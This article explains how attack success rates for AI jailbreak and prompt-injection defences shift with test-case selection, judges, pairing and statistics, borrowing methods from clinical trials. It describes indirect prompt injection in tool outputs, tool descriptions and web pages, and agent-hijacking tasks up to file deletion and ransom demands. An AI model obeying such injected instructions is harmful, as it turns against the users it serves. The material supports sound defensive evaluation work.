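# Attack Success Rates and Their Denominators: How the Choice of Test Cases Changes a Defence's Measured Effect

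## What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) is a standard measure of how well an AI system resists attempts to make it misbehave. Testers run a collection of attacks, count the ones that work, and divide by the number of attacks, or attack goals, included. To measure a defence, they do this with the defence off and then on, and report how far the rate fell. The result depends heavily on what the testers include in the denominator.

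In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser. Its *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that new safety measures cut the ASR from 23.6% to 11.2% in a broad evaluation built on 123 test cases. On a "challenge" set of four attack types that exploit features of the browser, such as form fields hidden in a page's code, the new measures cut the ASR from 35.7% to 0%. A writer could honestly report that the measures removed about half of the successful attacks (52.5%) or all of them, depending on which set of attacks was counted. Anthropic had also built some of the measures with the browser-specific attacks in mind, which makes the 100% reduction less surprising and less general.

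Anthropic may not have run exactly the same configuration on both sets. A controlled experiment by Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, is less open to this doubt. They tested agents (models that act through tools such as an email client) and placed identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in its written description. A simple defence, repeating the user's request to the agent, lowered the ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% for text in tool outputs, a cut of about 43%. For the same text in tool descriptions, the defence did not help, and the ASR rose from 51.1% to 54.6%.

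### Attacks, defences and test cases

Most of the attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), a jailbreak comes from the system's own user, who wants to get round restrictions on the model's output. A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, who adds instructions meant to override the more trusted ones from the application's developer. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. The user is often the victim. Indirect injection can work because models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

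A defence is anything that makes such attacks less likely to succeed. NIST lists many kinds, including training the model to resist attacks, marking off untrusted text in the prompt, scanning inputs and outputs with a separate detector, and limiting how many queries a user may send.

A test case is one situation in which an attack could work. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, each case gives an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising a user's messages, and places instructions for a malicious task in data the agent encounters along the way. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. A run is one execution of a test case, and two runs of the same case can end differently because a model's output varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term "judge" for whatever decides whether the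 attack worked, which can be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another model.

### Rates and reductions

Suppose a tester runs 200 cases. Without the defence 40 attacks succeed, so the baseline ASR is 20%. With the defence 10 succeed, so the defended ASR is 5%. The absolute reduction is the plain difference, 15 percentage points. The relative risk reduction (RRR) divides that difference by the baseline:

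RRR = (baseline ASR − defended ASR) / baseline ASR = (20 − 5) / 20 = 75%

A fall from 4 successes in 200 to 1 in 200 also gives an RRR of 75%, though the absolute reduction is only 1.5 points and the whole effect comes from three attacks. A reader who sees only the RRR can't tell these results apart. The RRR is negative when a defence raises the success rate (about −7% for the tool descriptions above) and undefined when the baseline is zero. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in its original evaluation succeeded against three of its newer models, even without the extra safeguards. Such a test set can't show a reduction, and Anthropic retired it.

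Both rates in the formula also have to come from the same cases. Suppose 50 of the 200 cases are especially dangerous and include 30 of the 40 undefended successes, so the baseline for those 50 is 60%. Comparing that 60% with the defended 5% from all 200 cases is a mixed-scope comparison, and the "92% reduction" it produces isn't true of any set of cases.

### The decisions that fix a scope

The scope of a rate is the rule for which cases count in its numerator and denominator. Testers set this rule through several decisions, which they don't always write down.

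They choose the attacks. NIST's hijacking tests included five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average ASR across the five was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than that and others far less, and the damage they would do varied just as widely. Adding or dropping one task would have moved the average. (How the mix of cases drives a reduction is the subject of the next section.)

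The choice of attacks can all but erase a defence's measured effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the ASR against its Claude Opus 4.5 model from 8.0% to 1.4%, an RRR of 82.5%. On the stronger attacks of its 2026 evaluation, the best safeguards of November 2025 took the same model from 17.6% to 16.7%, an RRR of about 5%. Anthropic had meanwhile replaced its judge and changed the model's reasoning settings, so the attacks may not account for the whole gap. I would be surprised if they didn't account for most of it, 

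though the published figures cannot settle the point.

Evaluators choose the targets, each of which is a model together with its settings and the software around it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried an attack that rewords requests persuasively on three open models, with 50 requests for each. By one judge's count, it succeeded on 22% of requests against Llama 2, 36% against Qwen3 and 100% against Vicuna. The pooled rate of 52.7% does not describe any of the three. The ranking of targets can also depend on the route of the attack. When the malicious text was in tool outputs, Sakib and colleagues measured success rates of 8.8% for Gemini-3-Flash and 54.9% for GPT-4.1. When it was in tool descriptions, the rates were 74.6% for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

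Evaluators choose what counts as one trial. An attempt-level rate is the share of single tries that succeed, while a goal-level rate is the share of goals that the attacker reaches in at least one of several tries. The difference can be large. When NIST allowed 25 tries at each of its five tasks instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Evaluators also choose which runs to leave out. *pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Tencent's toolkit for testing indirect prompt injection, drops runs that time out or end in an error. Anthropic counts only the attacks that the model encountered, since a browsing agent may never open the page that contains the attack. Both rules are reasonable, and both change the rate. If 1,000 planned attacks produce 30 successes and 400 of the attacks never reach the model, the ASR is 3% of all planned attacks or 5% of those that reached it.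 The rule matters most when the defence changes how many runs drop out, because the rates with and without the defence then cover different cases. This may have happened in Anthropic's browser pilot. The baseline of 23.6% fits 29 successes in 123 cases, but no whole number of successes in 123 gives the pilot's 11.2% (13 would be 10.6%, and 14 would be 11.4%). Some runs may have dropped out, or Anthropic may have averaged several runs per case.

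Finally, testers choose the judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that puts requests into languages with few speakers online. A judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 answers, or 96.0%. The count fell to 4, or 2.7%, when the judge was a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker. Testers must also decide how to count partial successes. Ying and colleagues keep a separate category for runs in which an agent quotes the malicious text without obeying it, and leave those runs out of the numerator.

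### Subsets and pairing

Two independent choices are often confused in reports of defences. A tester chooses whether to count the aggregate test set, meaning every case pooled into one rate, or only a subset of it. The tester also chooses whether to compare defended and undefended runs case by case, matching each defended run to an undefended run of the same case, or as two separate groups.

If the tester runs all 200 cases with and without the defence and records which runs belong to the same case, the full test set is paired. Pairing leaves the rates at 40 in 200 without the defence and 10 in 200 with it, but lets the tester see which cases changed. The 10 remaining successes might all come from the original 40, or some might be attacks that worked only with the defence on. The tester can't distinguish these possibilities from the two rates alone. Counting only the 50 dangerous cases, by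 contrast, raises the baseline from 20% to 60%, whether or not the runs are paired.

The experiment with tool outputs and tool descriptions paired its cases across all four of the benchmark's task suites, so cases can be paired without selecting a subset. Ying and colleagues did select a subset, the nine riskiest combinations of attack and delivery route from earlier screening, and then paired every defended run with its own baseline run. Their headline RRR of 71.8% is therefore a matched comparison, but it describes only those nine combinations, and matching does not make them representative.

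Anthropic's challenge set is also a subset, but the company does not mention pairing. Its November 2025 tests used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach based on earlier attempts. The number of attempts ranged from about 2,200 to 3,200 across the reported rates, so a full case-by-case match is unlikely.

Some studies select test cases by outcome. *InceptionRAG* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false documents for a model to retrieve and rely on, saves computation by testing defences only on samples where the attack had already worked. The attack success rate without the defence is therefore 100% on this subset, and cases where the attack works only with the defence in place are excluded. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares defended and undefended answers to the same queries, so its results can include these cases. The section on pairing presents a two-by-two table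 for counting them.

### What a rate is evidence about

Most people who look at the results of 200 finished runs want to know how the system will fare against attacks that nobody has run yet. Medical statisticians use the word "estimand" for the quantity a study is meant to estimate. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number. In a drug trial, the estimand compares what would happen to the same patients under different treatments. For a defence, it could be how much adding the defence to a system changes the chance of success over a stated population of attacks.

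The drug guidance also asks trial designers to decide in advance how to treat events that occur after treatment begins and make the results harder to interpret, such as a patient switching medicines. A similar event occurs when an attack never reaches the model because the defended agent went to another page. If evaluators drop that run, the success rate measures how the model handles attacks it sees, but if they count it as a failed attack, the rate measures how often the whole system comes to harm.

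Chouldechova and colleagues apply this thinking to jailbreaks. They argue that a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals is at issue, and what conditions the attacker works under. Two ASRs can then be compared if the quantities behind them are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately. They argue that published ASR comparisons are flawed in the same way as comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Poorly chosen test cases can also make an ASR inaccurate. They reread ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political requests, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. A high ASR on those prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

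A result's margin of error also depends on whether it describes only the cases tested or similar cases in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from its performance on all similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across similar questions in general. In the same way, an accurate record is enough to support "the defence cut the ASR by 75% on these 200 cases", but claiming that "the defence cuts the ASR for such attacks by 75%" also requires a reason to think that the 200 cases resemble the rest.

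That reason is harder to find for attacks than for exam questions, because attackers choose their methods after looking at the target. NIST staff and the UK AI Security Institute showed this with a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then wrote new attacks for that model and reached 81% on user tasks they had held back. The 11% can be accurate for attacks already in circulation, and the 81% for attacks by skilled people who have studied the model. A claim that a defence will stop a determined adversary needs evidence from the second kind of attack.

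## How the mix of test cases changes the reduction

Most test sets pool attacks that often work with attacks that rarely do. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, measured how often a single attempt succeeded against five models. The rate was at least 79% for categories such as phishing and high-risk medical advice, and as low as 60% for others, such as manipulation. Two defences lowered the overall rate, but their effect varied by category. When a defence helps with some groups of cases more than others, the measured reduction depends on how many cases from each group the test set includes.

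Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks, 100 high-risk and 900 low-risk. The defence stops most of the high-risk attacks that would have worked and stops no others.

| Group | Attacks | Successes, undefended | Successes, defended | Baseline ASR | Defended ASR | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Low-risk | 900 | 18 | 18 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 58.8% |

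"High-risk" here means only that an attack is likely to work, not that it would do more harm. Of the seven categories in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, adversarial requests about illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers (18.27%) but the highest rate of unsafe answers that someone could readily act on (13.28%).

### Averaging rates and averaging reductions

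The ASR of the whole set is a weighted mean of the group ASRs, and each group's weight is its share of the cases:

Baseline: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% = 6.8%

Defended: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

The absolute reduction averages in the same way (0.10 × 40 points + 0.90 × 0 points = 4.0 points), but the RRR doesn't. Weighting the two groups' RRRs by their share of cases gives 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 0% = 8%, whereas the overall RRR is 58.8%.

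To find the right weights, let p be a group's share of the cases, b its baseline ASR and d its defended ASR, and let B be the baseline ASR of the whole set. The aggregate RRR is the total reduction divided by B:

RRR = [sum over groups of p × (b − d)] / B

Multiplying and dividing each group's term by b changes nothing, but it splits the term into two recognisable parts:

RRR = sum over groups of (p × b / B) × ((b − d) / b)

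The first part is the group's share of the baseline successes, because p × b is proportional to the number of baseline successes in the group and B to the number in the whole set. The second part is the group's own RRR. The high-risk group makes up a tenth of the cases but has 50 of the 68 baseline successes, so its weight is 73.5%. The aggregate RRR is therefore 0.735 × 80% + 0.265 × 0% = 58.8%.

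Medical statisticians have known these weights for decades. They usually work with the risk ratio, which is the defended rate divided by the baseline, so RRR = 1 − risk ratio. Statisticians call a measure "collapsible" if its overall value is always some weighted average of the group values. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) proves that the overall risk ratio is the average of the group risk ratios, weighted by each group's share of the people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment. The epidemiologist Miettinen stated an equivalent rule in 1972 without proof.

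*Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* shows the difference between the two sets of weights in a drug trial broken down by patients' predicted risk. The RRR was −13% in the lowest-risk group, 27% in the middle group and 42% in the highest-risk group. Weighting these by the number of patients gives about 18%, while weighting by events in the untreated arm (15, 66 and 66) gives 30%, the trial's overall RRR. The −13% has little effect on this second average because the lowest-risk group had only 15 of the 147 events. It's also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −122% to 43%.

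If a group has no baseline successes, its RRR is undefined and its weight in the formula is zero. This doesn't affect the result if the group's attacks also fail with the defence on. If the defence makes a few of them succeed, however, those successes count towards the aggregate defended rate but are left out of the weighted mean. Testers can avoid the problem by calculating the aggregate RRR from the raw counts.

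### Baselines and defended rates from different sets

The example has three valid RRRs: 80% for the high-risk attacks, 0% for the low-risk attacks and 58.8% for everything. Mixing the scopes produces others. If a writer takes the baseline from the high-risk group and the defended rate from the whole set, the result is

(50 − 2.8) / 50 = 94.4%

Most of this reduction comes from switching the test cases. Even with no defence, going from the high-risk group's attack success rate of 50% to the whole set's 6.8% would look like an 86% reduction.

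The opposite mistake takes the baseline from the whole set and the defended rate from the high-risk group:

(6.8 − 10) / 6.8 = −47.1%

Now a defence that stops four in five of the dangerous attacks appears to make the system 47% more vulnerable than having none.

The group results, when available, provide a simple check for this kind of error. An aggregate RRR is an average of the group RRRs with positive weights, so it must fall between the smallest and the largest of them. Here that range is 0% to 80%, and both 94% and −47% fall outside it. A mixed-scope figure can still fall inside the range by chance, so passing the check is only weak evidence that the scopes match. The section on nine defences for a coding agent has real comparisons that mix scopes in this way.

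### Adding attacks to the set

Suppose the testers add 9,000 old attacks that never work against this model, with or without the defence. The set now has 10,000 attacks, but still 68 successes at baseline and 28 with the defence. The baseline ASR falls from 6.8% to 0.68%, the defended ASR from 2.8% to 0.28%, and the absolute reduction from 4.0 points to 0.4 points. The RRR is still 40/68, or 58.8%, because none of the baseline successes come from the added attacks.

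The RRR is therefore more stable than the absolute reduction when the test set is padded with dead attacks, but other additions can change it. Suppose the 9,000 extra attacks are low-risk and succeed 2% of the time with or without the defence. They add 180 successes to both counts, which become 248 without the defence and 208 with it, and the RRR drops to 16.1%. In both versions the defence prevents the same 40 successes and the absolute reduction is 0.4 points. The RRR differs because the second version adds successes that the defence doesn't prevent.

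Dropping the 900 low-risk attacks has the opposite effect, raising the RRR to 80%. Some testers go further and keep only the individual cases where the attack worked without the defence. This introduces other distortions, which the next section describes.

A low ASR is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe until we know how much of the denominator consists of attacks that no longer work on any system. We can also learn little from a high RRR about the attacks that succeed both with and without the defence, unless they make up a good part of the baseline successes.

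### A defence that does nothing

So far the defended and undefended runs have covered the same mix of attacks. When they don't, a useless defence can look effective.

Suppose a defence has no effect, so high-risk attacks succeed half the time and low-risk attacks 2% of the time whether it is on or off. The testers measure the baseline on the original 100 high-risk and 900 low-risk cases and get an ASR of 6.8%. They then test the defence on a different set of 1,000 cases, with 20 high-risk and 980 low-risk. The expected number of successes is 10 + 19.6 = 29.6, an ASR of about 3.0%. The drop from 6.8% to 3.0% looks like a 56% reduction, almost as large as the real reduction from the working defence.

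The comparison can even hide harm. Suppose the defence raises the success rate from 50% to 60% for high-risk attacks and from 2% to 3% for low-risk attacks. On the second set this gives 12 + 29.4 = 41.4 successes, or about 4.1%. The overall rate appears to fall by 39%, although the defence made both groups worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses once one splits the data into groups. (The useless defence is the disappearing kind, and the harmful defence the reversing kind.)

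*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests the reasoning of language models with a familiar example of Simpson's paradox. Department A of a university admits a smaller fraction of its applicants than Department B, yet it admits a larger fraction of both science and humanities applicants. This can happen when the departments have different mixes of applicants, so the overall rates don't show that Department A is unfair. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a similar pattern in real evaluations of language models trained to reduce one kind of social bias. The pooled results showed no deterioration on other kinds of bias, but when the researchers separated ambiguous questions from the rest, they found significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

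This can happen with attacks even if nobody swaps test sets on purpose. Suppose the testers rerun all 1,000 original cases with the useless defence on, but a slow server makes 80 of the high-risk runs time out, and they discard those runs. That leaves 20 high-risk and 900 low-risk runs with 28 expected successes, an ASR of 3.0% again. It can also happen when a developer tests a new version on this year's attacks and compares the result with last year's figure.

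### Reweighting to a common mix

The standard fix, which statisticians call standardisation, is to calculate the success rate in each group separately and then average those rates using the same mix of groups on both sides of the comparison. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) reports that demographers were already using it in the 1930s.

For the useless defence, the second test gives group rates of 50% and 2%. Applying the original mix (10% high-risk, 90% low-risk) gives 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% = 6.8%, which matches the baseline and removes the apparent reduction. The corrected figure is less precise because the defended rate for high-risk attacks comes from only 20 runs, so one extra success moves that rate by 5 points and the standardised ASR by half a point. The method also corrects only for differences between the groups that the testers separated,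 so bias remains if the 20 high-risk cases were easier to defend against than the original 100.

The common mix can differ from the mix in either test set. Someone about to deploy a system would rather know how well the defence works against the attacks the system will face. The table applies the working defence's group rates to four possible mixes.

| High-risk share of attacks | Baseline ASR | Defended ASR | Absolute reduction | RRR |
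|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.48% | 2.08% | 0.4 points | 16.1% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 4.0 points | 58.8% |
| 50% | 26% | 6% | 20 points | 76.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 80% |

The defence is the same in every row. Developers usually don't know the deployment mix, and in that case the honest result is a range of reductions over plausible mixes.

Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that standardising the defended and undefended rates separately works for any measure of effect, because the tester can calculate the measure from the two standardised rates. The alternative is to carry over each group's RRR and average them, weighting each group by its share of baseline successes in the new setting. Knowing the new mix of cases isn't enough to find those weights. Suppose the mix stays at 10% high-risk, but the deployed model is more resistant, and high-risk attacks succeed only 20% of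 the time without the defence. The high-risk group then accounts for 2.0 of the 3.8 points of baseline ASR, or 52.6%. If the defence still removes 80% of the successes in that group, the aggregate RRR falls from 58.8% to 42.1%, although the mix of cases and both group RRRs are unchanged.

### When a measured reduction carries over

That calculation assumed that the 80% relative reduction would hold against a tougher model. The alternative is to assume that the absolute reduction of 40 points would hold, but a 20% baseline cannot fall by 40 points. The prediction therefore depends on which measure stays constant when the baseline changes, and medical statisticians disagree sharply about this.

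Colnet and colleagues set out the conditions under which an effect can move from one population to another without a new trial. Every kind of case in the new population has to appear in the old one, and the effect within each kind has to be the same in both. Reweighting can then carry over any collapsible measure. The original overall figure can carry over unchanged if the effect is the same in every group, or if its size is unrelated to the weights, which for the RRR means unrelated to how often the attacks succeed without the defence. The working defence meets neither condition, since its RRR is 80% where attacks usually succeed and 0% where they seldom do, so its overall figure of 58.8% applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on.

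Some treatments reduce risk by the same proportion in different groups of patients. Colnet and colleagues give an example from trials of blood-pressure drugs. Without treatment, about 20% of patients at moderate risk had a stroke, compared with about 1.5% of patients at mild risk. The drugs gave a relative risk reduction (RRR) of 40% in both groups, but the absolute reduction was 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and 0.6 points in the mild-risk group. A doctor could therefore apply the 40% to a clinic with a different mix of these patients.

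Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002), in *Can we individualize the 'number needed to treat'?*, checked how stable measures of effect are as baseline risk varies, using a random selection of meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials). The risk ratio and the odds ratio were both reasonably stable, with concordance rates of at least 82%, compared with 54% to 65% for absolute differences. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. A fall in risk from 50% to 10% takes the odds from 1 to 1/9, so the odds ratio is 1/9, whereas the risk ratio is 1/5.

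Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that medicine should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. Their main argument is mathematical. If a treatment's odds ratio is constant, its risk ratio must move towards 1 (no effect) as the outcome becomes more common, so the risk ratio reflects the baseline as well as the treatment. They found this pattern in 140,620 trials, and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats a related argument, that a single risk ratio can't hold across widely varying baselines because probabilities can't exceed 100%. For example, no treatment can double a baseline risk of 60%.

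Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, reply that the mathematical argument is circular, because a constant odds ratio is both its assumption and its conclusion. They compared the odds ratio and the risk ratio with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and found that stability varied by setting. In some meta-analyses, the risk ratio was stable and the odds ratio wasn't. Doi's side restates the original position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), a response to an earlier critique by Chu and colleagues.

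Xiao and colleagues have the stronger argument. The 140,620 trials covered many different treatments, and the lack of an overall association between odds ratios and prevalence doesn't show that any one treatment has a constant odds ratio. The ceiling at 100% is a problem for treatments that raise risk, but a defence that works has a risk ratio below 1, and multiplying any baseline by 0.2, for example, gives a possible probability. This doesn't establish that the risk ratio is constant, however. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, describe both constant-ratio models as purely empirical and propose a curve on which patients at moderate risk gain the most. *Clinical dichotomania* (2023) found that neither ratio was constant in a trial of irbesartan, a blood-pressure drug, against kidney disease.

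The odds ratio can also change when test cases are pooled, even if it is the same in every group. Huitfeldt and colleagues give an example in which a drug has an odds ratio of exactly 3 in men and exactly 3 in women, but 2.83 in everyone together, which no weighted average of the two groups' values could produce. The comparison in their example is unbiased. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that the discrepancy is trivial when the outcome is rare, because the odds ratio and the risk ratio are then nearly equal. The choice between the two ratios therefore hardly matters for attacks that succeed 2% of the time, but it does matter for attacks that succeed half the time.

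The choice between the risk ratio and the odds ratio matters most when someone uses a test result to predict what happens against stronger attacks. In the high-risk group, the defence cut the attack success rate from 50% to 10%. If better attackers pushed the undefended rate to 90%, the defended rate would be 18% assuming a constant risk ratio, but 50% assuming a constant odds ratio. For weaker attacks with an undefended rate of 5%, the predictions would be 1.0% and 0.6%.

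Knowing how a defence works can help testers choose between these measures. Colnet and colleagues show that when a treatment prevents bad outcomes and never causes them, the RRR within a group is the share of bad outcomes it prevents. A detector that catches 80% of malicious messages, regardless of how persuasive they would have been to the model, would therefore have an RRR of 80% at every baseline. Training that makes a model slightly less likely to follow malicious instructions might behave more like a constant odds ratio, because strong attacks would still succeed while weak ones would fail. This is a guess about mechanisms, which testers can check by plotting the reduction against the baseline across groups of attacks.

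If a defence also causes some attacks to succeed, its RRR will vary with the baseline success rate, even if it prevents the same proportion of attacks at every baseline. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives the example of a hypothetical drug that prevents 25% of bad outcomes but causes one extra bad outcome per 100 patients over five years. For patients with a baseline risk of 20%, the drug lowers the risk to 16%, an RRR of 20%. Patients with a baseline risk of 4% get no net benefit, because the drug prevents one bad outcome per 100 patients and causes another. Similarly, a defence that introduces successes at a small, steady rate would look good on a test set of strong attacks and useless on a set of weak ones.

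When a defence does net harm, the RRR has the wrong denominator. Colnet and colleagues quote the statistician Mindel Sheps, who argued in 1958 that the right one is the number of people "who could have been affected". A defence can prevent only attacks that would have succeeded, and it can cause successes only among attacks that would have failed. The harmful defence above, which raised the success rate of low-risk attacks from 2% to 3%, has an RRR of −50%, but it turned only about 1% of the failing attacks into successes. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) uses this idea to build a measure whose denominator depends on the direction of the effect but which is still collapsible.

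Attacks on AI systems test these methods harder than most drug trials do, because attackers can invent new kinds of attack. Applying the November 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.5 to the stronger attacks of 2026, which succeeded 17.6% of the time undefended, gives a predicted defended rate of 3.1% with a constant risk ratio and 3.4% with a constant odds ratio. Anthropic measured 16.7%. Its changes of judge and settings may explain part of the gap, but the choice between the two ratios explains almost none of it. If the 2026 attacks were of kinds missing from the earlier test, no reweighting of the 2025 results could have predicted how well the safeguards would work against them.

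## What pairing adds and what selecting cases distorts

Pairing keeps the mix of attacks the same in both conditions. It also sorts the cases into four outcomes, shown below for the earlier example of 200 cases, with 40 successes before the defence and 10 after.

| | Attack succeeds with the defence | Attack fails with the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without the defence | a = 6 | b = 34 | 40 |
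| Attack fails without the defence | c = 4 | d = 156 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The b cases are the prevented successes and the c cases are the introduced ones. With n for the total number of cases, the two rates are

Baseline ASR = (a + b) / n = 40 / 200 = 20%

Defended ASR = (a + c) / n = 10 / 200 = 5%

Subtracting one from the other cancels a and leaves an absolute reduction of (b − c) / n. Dividing that by the baseline cancels n:

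RRR = (b − c) / (a + b) = (34 − 4) / 40 = 75%

A similar-looking figure is the prevention-only share, which is the fraction of the original successes that no longer work:

Prevention-only share = b / (a + b) = 34 / 40 = 85%

It leaves out c, so it is higher than the RRR by c / (a + b), which is 10 points here. The two figures are equal only when there are no introduced successes.

The two ASRs alone do not determine the prevention-only share. With the same RRR of 75%, the share is 75% if all 10 defended successes come from the original 40 (b = 30, c = 0) and 100% if all 10 are new (b = 40, c = 10).

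The prevention-only share also can't go below zero, so it is a poor summary of a defence that might do harm. If a = 10, b = 30 and c = 50, the ASR rises from 20% to 30% and the RRR is −50%, but the prevention-only share is still 75%.

### Variation between cases and between runs

Suppose the testers had used 200 cases for the baseline and a different 200 for the defence, both drawn at random from the same large pool. One set might contain more easy targets. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two exam candidates, one who sat last year's exam and one who sat this year's. A 10-point gap between their scores could arise because one exam was harder. If both sat the same exam, the same gap is better evidence of a difference between the candidates.

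The statistical version uses the variance of a difference. Let U be 1 if an attack succeeds without the defence and 0 if it fails, and let D be the same for the run with the defence. Then

Var(U − D) = Var(U) + Var(D) − 2 × Cov(U, D)

The covariance is zero when the two runs use separate sets of cases. With paired cases, it is positive when attacks that get past the defence tend also to work without it. Subtracting it removes the variation that the runs share because they use the same cases.

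In the example, Var(U) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and Var(D) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The covariance is the share of cases that succeed both times minus the product of the two rates, or 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance, so the variance of the difference falls from 0.2075 to 0.1675. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference. It is 3.2 points for separate sets and 2.9 for paired cases.

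This gain is small because the defence works. Only 6 attacks succeed in both conditions, so the two sets of results are weakly correlated. In the extreme table, where all 10 attacks that succeed against the defence fail without it, the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is 3.4 points, larger than with separate sets of cases. Pairing adds the most precision when the two conditions give similar results, as with a weak defence or two versions of the same defence.

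Pairing can't remove the variation between repeated runs of one case. Wang calls this variation "prediction noise" and the variation between questions "data noise", and measures both across more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference was usually about the same as the variance of a single model's score, or roughly half the variance of an unpaired comparison between two similar models. Most of the remaining variance was typically prediction noise, which testers can reduce by averaging several runs of each case.

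On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired analysis can find a significant difference between two typical models only if they differ by at least 11 points. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from tests of whether answers are correct, and Wang leaves open how far they apply to other kinds of test. The figures could well be different for attacks, especially if most attacks either nearly always work or nearly always fail.

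### Testing the difference and estimating its size

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a paired difference could be chance. If the defence makes no difference to the overall rate, a case that changes is equally likely to change in either direction, so the changed cases behave like tosses of a fair coin. The a and d cases didn't change and drop out. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (34 − 4) / √38 = 4.87

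If there were no true difference, z would fall more than 1.96 from zero in either direction about 5% of the time, and 4.87 or more from zero about one time in a million.

The approximation behind z is less accurate when few cases change. With 7 prevented successes and 1 introduced, z is 6 / √8 = 2.12 and the p-value is 0.034. The exact p-value is twice the chance of at most one head in eight tosses of a fair coin, or 2 × 9/256 = 0.070. The "mid-p" version subtracts the probability of the observed result, 8/256, to give 0.039. The same data can therefore fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold, depending on the method used.

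Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, take these counts from a study of 21 children's airways before and after a stem cell transplant. They compared the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, using a 5% threshold. The exact version was far too cautious. Its false-positive rate averaged 2%, and they advise against ever reporting it. They also reject a "continuity-corrected" version that appears in well-known textbooks. The false-positive rate of the plain z exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%, and that of the mid-p version never exceeded 5%. The mid-p test is therefore a sensible default for a small set of attacks. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to report on clinical AI, notes that analysts often prefer it for small and moderate samples.

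A p-value doesn't give the size of the effect. With 34 prevented successes and 4 introduced, z is 4.87 whether a is 6 or 366, but the RRR is 75% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. A confidence interval for the risk ratio covers this gap. The paired risk ratio is (a + c) / (a + b), or 10/40 = 0.25. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and then convert back. In the notation used here, the standard error of the logarithm is

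SE = √[(b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))] = √[38 / (40 × 10)] = 0.308

The 95% interval for the logarithm is ln(0.25) ± 1.96 × 0.308, which runs from −1.99 to −0.78. Converting back gives a risk ratio between 0.14 and 0.46, so the RRR is 75% with an interval from 54% to 86%. Ignoring the pairing would give 51% to 87%. A more elaborate interval by Bonett and Price (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*, gives 55% to 86%, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. It matters more when only a handful of attacks succeed, and the simple formula fails outright when none succeed with the defence on. (The section on reporting covers small counts.)

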